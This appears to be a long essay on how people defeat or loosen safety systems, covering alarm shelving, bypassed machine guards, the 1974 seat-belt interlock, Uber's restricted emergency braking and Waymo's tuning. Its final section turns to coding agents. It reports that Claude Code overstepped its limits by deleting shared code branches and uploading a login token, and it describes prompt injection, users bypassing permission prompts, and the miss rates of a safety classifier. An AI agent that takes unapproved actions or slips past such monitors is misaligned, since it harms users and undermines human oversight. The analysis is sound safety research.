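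But averages can hide a flood of alarms. Suppose a plant has one alarm every ten minutes for a month, which is 144 a day, and then has 275 extra alarms in 11 minutes, as at Milford Haven. The monthly average rises only to about 153 a day, far below the target of 288, and the time spent in flood stays well under 1%. Of the measures of alarm frequency in the table, only the limit on the busiest ten minutes would reveal the problem. The targets also don't cover misses, where a problem occurs and no alarm sounds, so a plant could meet all of them by deleting alarms it needs.

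Some alarms are a nuisance only temporarily, for example when a sensor needs repair. The standards let operators *shelve* such an alarm, which means silencing it for a limited time while the system keeps a record. SINTEF's *Principles for alarm systems design* describes two other ways to hide an alarm. Filtering makes it unavailable everywhere in the system, while suppression removes it from the main displays but leaves it visible at a more detailed level.

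Shelving gives staff a controlled way to silence alarms they might otherwise silence unofficially. Unlike the altitude warning at Guam, a shelved alarm comes back automatically when its time runs out, and the shelving is logged. But the alarm gives no protection while it is shelved, and someone who shelves the same alarm every shift has in effect removed it.

These measures probably help, because an operator who gets one or two alarms in ten minutes has time to check each one. The evidence that they prevent accidents is much weaker. Accident investigations, such as the one in Oklahoma, cover sites where something went wrong. They can show that a site lacked an alarm philosophy, but not how many sites without one ran safely, or how many with a good one still had an explosion. A better test would follow many plants before and after they rationalised their alarms, and count missed warnings as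 well as alarms.

### Defeated machine guards

A machine guard interrupts work more directly than an alarm does. Many metalworking machines have a door or cover with an interlock, a device that stops dangerous movement when someone opens the guard. A worker can defeat the interlock by removing it or by bridging its switch so that the machine behaves as if the guard were closed.

Germany's statutory accident insurers repeatedly found in accident investigations that workers had bypassed machine guards, but they did not know why and had no reliable estimate of how common this was (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*). In September 2003, the insurers' research institute and the metal-industry insurers therefore began a two-year project that combined an empirical analysis with a review of documents. They examined the results from technical, ergonomic,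 psychological and organisational perspectives.

They found that workers had tampered with more than a third of all protective devices on metalworking machines, according to a later publication from DGUV, the umbrella body for the insurers. This figure doesn't show what share of workers defeated guards, because one worker may defeat many or none.

The tampering often happened while workers were setting up a machine, converting it for another job or looking for a fault. These tasks can require someone to see or reach the moving parts, which a guard prevents. According to DGUV's project description, maintenance was in some cases impossible unless the worker first bypassed the guard. For that task, the guard has a false-block rate of 100%, however well it works during normal production, and a worker told to do the job cannot do it and also leave the guard in place.

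*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), written with the German insurers, attributes most tampering to flaws in the design of the machine's safeguards. If a guard makes operation, cleaning or troubleshooting difficult, workers come to see it as harassment and have a strong incentive to get around it.

A newer survey suggests that the problem is still common. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that the German insurers' research institute questioned 840 workplace safety specialists between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022. The results indicate that guards were manipulated on more than a quarter of machines, sometimes permanently, and that this caused about 10,000 injuries a year, including some deaths. Company managers mostly tolerated the tampering.

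The 2006 figure of a third is a share of protective devices in metalworking, while the newer figure of a quarter is a share of machines, so the difference doesn't show a decline. A machine usually has several guards, and if one defeated guard is enough to count the whole machine, the share of guards that workers had defeated could be far below a quarter.

The injury figure is also hard to interpret without the total number of injuries on machines. If workers have tampered with a quarter of machines and use them as much as the others, about a quarter of all injuries would happen on those machines even if the tampering added no risk. Measuring the added risk requires comparing injury rates on similar machines with and without working guards. Tampering almost certainly adds some risk, because a bridged interlock cannot stop the machine when someone reaches in. The size of the effect is much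 less certain, and safety specialists' estimates of it may be fairly inaccurate.

### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

Designers who follow ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, are supposed to consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock. In an amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007) noted that alternative modes of operation can remove the temptation. The 2013 edition added a way to evaluate the motive, according to the sensor manufacturer SICK.

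*ISO 14119 (2013)*, by the interlock maker Fortress Safety, describes a four-step process that begins with basic rules for choosing and installing an interlock. For example, some contactless switches lack the coding needed to distinguish the guard's own actuator from a substitute, and designers may use them only if nobody is reasonably likely to defeat them.

The designer then looks for motives to defeat the guard. For each task that people do on the machine, such as loading it, changing a tool or clearing a jam, the designer asks whether it can be done with the guard working. If it can, the designer asks what a worker would still gain by defeating the guard, such as faster work or a view of the cutting edge.

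If workers have a motive to bypass a guard, the designer tries to remove that motive. A common solution is a mode for setup or maintenance, in which the machine runs with the guard open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. The worker gets access without losing all protection, and the guard works normally again when the machine returns to production. Similarly, some AI developers give verified users access to less restricted models.

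If a motive remains after that, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat. The trade magazine SHP lists several methods, including placing the device out of reach, coding it so that a spare actuator will not work, and testing it regularly to detect tampering. The order of the steps matters because workers who cannot maintain a machine with the guard closed still have to do the job, and they may look for a cruder way around a tamper-resistant interlock.

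The evidence on whether this approach works is disappointing, though not conclusive. Since 2006, laws and standards have come to address tampering more, and both manufacturers and the companies that use machines now have a duty to prevent it. Yet DGUV reports that tampering still causes accidents and that safety experts in many industries still see it. Machines can stay in use for decades, so many in the newer survey may predate the 2013 standard. A useful study would inspect machines from before and after 2013 that do the same work, and compare how many guards were still intact.

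The managers' tolerance suggests another reason better design may not be enough. An assessment under ISO 14119 looks at what a worker gains from defeating a guard, but the company also gains if the machine produces more. SHP reports that, in HSE's experience, tampering often recurs within the same organisations. Management could be part of the cause, but the pattern could also arise because a company keeps using the same badly designed machines.

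## The 1974 seat-belt interlock

New cars sold in the United States for the 1974 model year had an interlock, much like the ones on machine guards, that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. It was meant to get more people to wear them. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that in cars older than the 1972 models, only about a fifth of people wore an available lap belt, and one in twenty wore an available shoulder belt. Wearing belts could have prevented an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 US traffic deaths in 1972.

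NHTSA preferred restraints that did not rely on drivers. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), from January 1972 manufacturers could install either automatic restraints, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that went on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, which drivers could permanently silence by leaving the belt buckled behind them. When automatic restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA required interlocks from August 15, 1973, as an interim measure.

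### How it worked and misfired

A sensor detected whether someone was sitting in a front seat, and a circuit checked that the person sat down before buckling the belt or pulling it out by more than four inches. The person had to repeat this sequence each time the car started, so leaving the belt buckled no longer worked.

A heavy bag of groceries or a dog on the front seat could set off the passenger sensor and stop the car from starting. The interlock also blocked people who only wanted to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars by telephone. Of these, 19% reported an interlock malfunction, and 9% said the car would not start even after they had fastened the belt. About half of those who reported a malfunction were still driving with it.

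Even an interlock that worked perfectly could seem unreasonable to a driver, because very few trips end in a crash. Its detection of an unfastened belt was nearly always correct, but driving unbelted rarely led to harm. About one driver in nine gave short trips as a reason for getting around the device.

### Belt use in interlock cars

Westefeld and Phillips sent observers to road junctions in 19 US metropolitan areas to look into stopped cars and note the licence plates. Each car's model year was then confirmed from state records. Between February and October 1974, the observers recorded 29,751 people in the front seats of 1974 cars and 8,276 in 1973 cars, which had only the light and buzzer. In February, 76% of people in the 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 27% in the 1973 cars. By October the figures were 51% and 28%.

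Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar difference at 138 sites in six areas. *Buckling Up* reports that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. In 1972 cars, the figure was 25% with a buzzer and 23% without one, so the early buzzer had very little effect.

The interlock may not have caused all of the increase, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt that put both the lap and shoulder straps on anyone who buckled it. The rise in people wearing both straps, from 3% in 1973 cars to 64% in 1974 cars in February, is therefore a poor measure of the interlock's effect. The share of people wearing any belt is a better measure, although the new belt could have affected that too.

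People who buy new cars may also differ from people who drive older ones, but the telephone interviews provide some evidence that the interlock changed behaviour. Among 1,284 drivers who said they usually went without a belt in an older car, 52% reported wearing one in their 1974 car. Drivers' reports of their own belt use closely matched what the observers saw.

### Who disabled it

A third of the drivers in the telephone survey said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car. Another 13% left it working but tricked it at least some of the time, and 23% said they would like to disable it. About a third of the drivers who wanted to disable it had never got around to it, while others thought the job too complicated or feared damaging the ignition. The most common reasons for disabling or tricking the device were inconvenience and an uncomfortable belt.

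People who had owned their car longer were more likely to report a disabled interlock. Among those who had owned it for up to six months, 30% reported one, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. Disabled interlocks were also more common among people who drove more and so were more exposed to crashes. Of those who drove 20,000 miles a year or more, 43% reported one, compared with 28% of those who drove under 10,000.

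NHTSA had some warning of this. Before the rule took effect, the agency paid for a test on rental cars, the only such study the Transportation Research Board could find. Drivers used belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips in cars with either of two buzzer systems, and 56% of trips in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Rental customers have little reason to tamper with a car they will return in a few days, so the test could not show how owners would treat the device over a year.

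### Comparing the interlock with a buzzer

Model year 1975 allowed a better comparison, because manufacturers changed the system partway through. The first cars had interlocks. For a short time after Congress acted against the interlock, dealers sold cars in which it was disconnected but a light and buzzer continued until the driver buckled up. Like the interlock, this buzzer system checked that the driver sat down before buckling, so a permanently buckled belt would not silence it. Later cars had a light and buzzer that stopped after four to eight seconds.

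In *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, Westefeld and Phillips (1976) interviewed 3,153 drivers of 1975 cars and asked which system their car had when they got it. They had also observed some of these drivers on the road.

| System when new | Drivers interviewed | Said they wore a belt | Seen wearing a belt | Said the system had been disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 818 | 50% | 50% | 36% |
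| Continuous light and buzzer | 326 | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 1,061 | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| None | 311 | 24% | 31% | – |

The short reminder had by far the lowest removal rate because it hardly bothered anyone, but it was also easy to ignore and increased belt use the least. The continuous buzzer was removed less often than the interlock and increased belt use more.

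Disabling the interlock usually disabled the other warnings too. By the time of the interviews, 48% of the drivers whose cars had come with an interlock no longer had a working one. Of that 48%, only a quarter still had a light and buzzer of some kind, and the rest had no warning.

The higher removal rate explains only part of the interlock's poorer result. If drivers who had lost every warning wore belts 24% of the time, like drivers whose cars never had one, belt use would have to be about 68% in cars with a working interlock and about 82% in cars with a working continuous buzzer to produce the totals in the table. The two groups of drivers may also have differed. A buyer who hated belts could have asked the dealer to disconnect everything and would then appear in the table under "none", which would leave the buzzer group with drivers who were more willing to wear belts. The number of cars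 with the continuous buzzer was also fairly small. The table is good evidence that a persistent buzzer can work about as well as an interlock, but it doesn't prove that the buzzer is better.

### Repeal

Most drivers disliked the interlock. In the 1974 survey, 59% had an unfavourable impression of it and 36% a favourable one. Even among people who usually wore both straps, 41% were unfavourable. Some drivers wrote to their members of Congress. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, in *auto seat belts*, called the dashboard light "harmless and probably helpful" but objected to "the long hand of government denying my ability to start my car".

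On October 27, 1974, little more than a year after the interlock rule took effect, a new law barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. The eight-second limit was still in the U.S. Code (2009). NHTSA responded to the law with the four-to-eight-second reminder, which became standard in cars built after February 1975. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that duration.

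Car owners could easily get rid of existing interlocks. Federal law restricts businesses such as dealers from disabling a car's safety equipment, but the U.S. Code exempted belt interlocks and buzzers until 2012. Among men who drove 1974 cars, 24% had disabled the interlock themselves and 3% said a dealer or salesman had done it. Among men with 1975 cars, 10% had disabled the warning system themselves and 12% said a dealer had.

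The interlock is therefore evidence both for and against strict safeguards. In the month of the repeal, belt use was almost twice as high in 1974 cars as in 1973 cars, even though a third of owners had disabled the device. The removals did not cancel the benefit, because most owners who disabled the interlock probably went back to wearing belts about as often as before. But because of public anger at the interlock, NHTSA also lost the power to require a continuous buzzer, which might have kept much of the increase in belt use with less resistance.

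### What the repeal cost

Much of the decline in belt use came before the repeal. Use in 1974 cars had fallen from 76% to 51% by October 1974, and was 43% the following June. By then, people in Ford and General Motors cars that had come with an interlock were not significantly more likely to wear a belt than those in cars that had come with the short reminder.

Little of the increase in belt use lasted. *Safety Belt Usage* (Kirschner Associates, 1977), a roadside survey of 84,682 drivers, reports that between August 1976 and March 1977, 25% of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 20% in 1973 cars and 18.5% in 1976 cars. *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* (Robertson, 1976) also found only modest gains. In early 1976, about two thirds of drivers in 1974, 1975 and 1976 models wore no belt, compared with more than three quarters in older cars.

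The one-piece belt had a more lasting effect. In the Kirschner survey, 23% of drivers in 1974 cars wore both straps, compared with 6% in 1973 cars. The figure was still 17% in 1976 cars, which had no interlock, so most of the gain probably came from the belt's design.

The number of injuries the interlock prevented is harder to establish. *An Evaluation of the 1974 and 1975 Restraint Systems* (Scott, Flora and Marsh, 1976) examined 9,186 people in the front seats of 1973 to 1975 cars that were towed away after crashes. People in 1974 cars were eight times as likely to be wearing both lap and shoulder belts as people in 1973 cars, but moderate or worse injuries were not measurably less common. Yet in these crashes, wearing both belts reduced the chance of such an injury by 42%, and wearing a lap belt alone reduced it by 27%.

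If people in crashes had worn belts at the rates seen on the street, those reductions would imply about 19% fewer moderate or worse injuries in 1974 cars than in 1973 cars. The sample may have been too small to detect that difference. People most likely to crash may also have been the least likely to buckle up. Belt wearers may also have had milder crashes, which would make belts look more protective than they were.

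Claims about how many deaths the repeal caused in the long run go well beyond this evidence. The Detroit Bureau, an automotive news site, suggests in a retrospective that it led to 175,000 unnecessary deaths over 35 years, or 5,000 a year. In October 1974, 49% of people in 1974 cars were unbelted, compared with 72% in 1973 cars, about a third fewer. A third of the 10,000 to 15,000 deaths that belts might have prevented in 1972 is roughly 3,300 to 5,000 a year. To reach 175,000, interlocks would have had to save 5,000 lives a year from the first year, when most cars on the road didn't have one. Owners would also have had to stop disabling them.

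The estimate also leaves out the later rise in belt use. In the 1980s, states began requiring people to wear belts, and by 2002, 75% of people in the front seats wore them, according to *Buckling Up*. Interlocks would have affected fewer drivers by then. The repeal probably led to some deaths in the late 1970s, when belt use was low and new cars had only the short reminder. Nobody can calculate how many without knowing how fast owners would have disabled later interlocks and whether manufacturers would have made them less annoying.

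### Later reminders

The short reminder had almost no effect on belt use. In a 1976 test for NHTSA, described by the Transportation Research Board, researchers fitted 818 rental cars in Phoenix with different reminders and watched drivers leave the airport. With the eight-second version, 13.1% of drivers wore both straps, compared with 12.8% with no reminder. The most effective system added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and a check that the driver had sat down before fastening the belt. This test is more convincing than the owner survey because the researchers chose which cars got which system, although it did not include an interlock.

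Congress removed the eight-second limit in 2012, but the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* section still forbids a standard that requires an interlock. Manufacturers had already begun to install longer reminders voluntarily. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), most new vehicles have front-seat warnings that last at least 90 seconds, which the agency takes as a sign that consumers accept them. Front-seat belt use had reached 91.6% by 2022, mostly for other reasons, such as belt laws and their enforcement.

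An experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests that an interlock can still increase belt use more than a modern reminder, even one made longer and more insistent, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The interlock let the engine start but kept the car out of gear until the driver buckled up. Six of the 16 part-time belt users who tried it got around it at least once, for example by waiting for it to switch off. It also blocked all 16 people who said they always wore a belt the first time they tried it, because they were used to putting the car in gear before buckling up.

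NHTSA's 2025 rule requires a persistent reminder instead. If someone in a front outer seat is unbelted, a warning must sound for at least 30 seconds when the car starts, and continuously whenever the car is moving at 10 km/h or faster. The rule was due to apply to front seats from September 2026, but manufacturers said they needed more time to redesign and test their systems. In an April 2026 interim rule, NHTSA gave them until September 1, 2028.

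## Emergency braking in Uber's self-driving test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber developed the system and operated the cars, so it also decided how often the system's safeguards would act.

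The system could brake hard on its own, but Uber had restricted this because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used its type and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing.

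| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | System predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and other, alternating | System predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | System predicts that she will stay still, then that she will travel along the next lane |
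| 1.5 | 44 | Other | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | System recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Warning sounds, and system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Safety driver turns the steering wheel |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

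### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, which the NTSB report calls *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. But the car did not alert the driver when the second began.

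If the danger remained after the second was up, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded a warning and began to slow gradually, because it would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The delay loosened emergency braking, which remained but acted later and in fewer situations. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report in The Information, based on two anonymous sources at Uber, that the company had also made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

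Needless braking can be dangerous as well as uncomfortable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count does not show how many of these followed an unnecessary stop.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing only the delay or only the braking limits would not have prevented the collision. If the software had braked immediately but kept to its limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. If it had waited a second and then braked as hard as the road surface allowed, the car would have hit her at about 36 mph. Braking that hard without the delay could have stopped the car in about 21 metres, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

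### Volvo's automatic braking

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car, but Uber disabled these safeguards whenever its own system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. False alarms were not the stated reason for disabling the safeguards.

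Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. It hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo's brakes came on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so braking even at that point could have made a large difference. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, ran a more independent test. It drove a standard XC90 at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided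 the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The safety driver

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's was restricted, so the remaining protection was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it.

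The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But people are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. This driver had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. The second employee could also have noticed a hazard or a driver watching television. Cameras inside the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

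### What the Board blamed

The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that three failures at Uber contributed: the company didn't adequately assess safety risks, didn't oversee its drivers effectively, and did too little to keep them from becoming complacent about automation. The Board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

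The Board addressed the delay and the disabled Volvo system in separate findings and did not name either in that list. It found that Uber increased the risks of testing by not having the car brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. The Board accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that makes mistakes, but it was concerned that Uber had combined the delay with other restrictions and left too few safeguards to catch an error.

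The website Visual Expert argues that the Board should have listed the driving system as a contributing factor, because the system failed to identify Herzberg and then waited another second before warning the driver. The Board's emphasis on the driver is defensible, since an attentive driver would have had more time to act than the emergency braking did. But the Board also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation, so Uber should not have relied so heavily on one person to do it.

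### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them on December 20, 2018. By then, Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on while the car drove itself. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority. These changes took about nine months and resolved the conflict that had led Uber to disable Volvo's system.

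Uber also shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. The software could now brake hard even when braking would only reduce the force of a crash, and the car's deceleration could build up four times as fast. The software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

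Uber put a second employee back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it ran the new tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. A car needs less than a third of the distance to stop at 25 mph than at 45 mph, so it rarely has to brake hard at the last moment. The result suggests that the delay had become unnecessary, perhaps because the software had become better at recognising hazards, but it does not show how many false alarms there would have been at 45 mph.

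### More assertive driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service without safety drivers. Its cars were once known for extreme caution. Waymo's Chris Ludwick says in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company has been making them "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, if a delivery truck blocks the lane, a Waymo may now cross a double yellow line to get around it.

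Waymo's earlier caution also put off some customers. One regular passenger told Bindley that until recently she would not take a Waymo downtown because the cars were not agile enough. One of the cars had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now uses them there. However, police saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, and a pedestrian described one that began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it.

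The crash figures do not suggest a large increase in serious harm. In December 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. If the two figures measure the same thing, Waymo's rate fell from 9% to 5% of the human rate. But both date from after the change in driving style had begun, and neither separates the effect of that change from other improvements. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* reports that a reinsurer found 92% fewer bodily injury claims, a figure with the same limitation. A better test would compare crashes and traffic violations on the same roads before and after each change in tuning.

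Waymo has also issued several recalls, but it is uncertain whether they are related to assertive driving. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In describing the defect, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. That hints at a link between these features and passing school buses, but it is not evidence that the broader change in driving style was responsible.

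Waymo finished updating the cars' software by November 17, but school officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more violations after that date (The Washington Times, 2025). Another violation, in January 2026, followed a mistake by a remote human assistant (School Bus Fleet, 2026), so the car's tuning cannot explain every case.

Other recalls concerned roadworks. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes followed between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 6, but three cars entered a closed lane three days later. These incidents caused no collisions or injuries.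 The cars had failed to recognise closed lanes properly, which sounds more like poor detection than a greater willingness to take risks.

In another incident, which looks more like a failure to wait, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting November 11. On November 19 the company filed two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes, at least for now, is to keep its cars off freeways everywhere, which also prevents all the freeway trips they would have made safely.

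## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can work on a programmer's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, checking each result before choosing the next step. The commands run in the shell, a text interface that lets a program do nearly everything the user can. A single command can delete a folder, send private data to a stranger or take down a live website.

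*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some dangerous mistakes made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one case, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic calls the agent overeager in such cases, meaning that it was trying to help but took a step the user would not have approved. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection.

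The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user a proposed action to allow or refuse. When Anthropic launched a new mode for Claude Code in 2026, the default was still to ask before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Because the agent asks about everything, no dangerous command gets past the prompt unflagged, but every harmless command is also stopped until someone answers, which makes the false-block rate 100%. The user has to do all the work of telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

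When Anthropic described the new mode, it reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign of *approval fatigue*, which is alarm fatigue in people who must approve an agent's actions one by one.

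The approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. People also reject plans because they want something done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give more direct evidence: software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, so developers shouldn't assume it shows trust in the agent.

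### How users escape the prompts

A user who is tired of prompts can choose "don't ask again" for a type of command or write an allow rule, which approves matching commands in advance. Claude Code also has a bypass mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic recommends against using it outside an isolated environment.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow and fairly safe, such as one that lets the agent run a program that tidies code. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a general programming language such as Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically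 equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. Allowing every Python command therefore removes most of the protection, though the user may think they are only loosening it.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes anyone who escaped the prompts even once and combines a complete bypass with what may be a small exception, so it isn't a removal rate. The 25% is closer to one, although it counts sessions, not people, and some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines where the agent could do little harm. Even so, a quarter of sessions is a large share for a mode that Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. Programmers can turn off the prompts by changing a setting,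 whereas the roughly one-third of drivers who disabled the seat-belt interlock had to tamper with their cars.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, checks actions without asking the user about each one.

In auto mode, Claude Code immediately runs tools on a fixed allowlist that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files. It still applies the user's narrow allow rules but suspends the very broad ones. It also edits files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers normally keep a history of those files and can undo a change.

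Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. It blocks only the actions that fail this slower check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps the agent's explanations from causing a bad decision and keeps hostile text in web pages from reaching the classifier. But if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

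When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The figures on bypass mode come from before this change, so they cannot show whether auto mode has led people to stop using bypass mode.

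### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic tested the filter alone and then together with the second check.

| Test | Cases | Filter alone | Filter and second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks on employees' real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check, applied to the filter's blocks, removed about 95% of the false ones but let through about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught. If one in a thousand checked actions were dangerous, about 1% of blocks would be correct with the filter alone, and about 17% with both checks.

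The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

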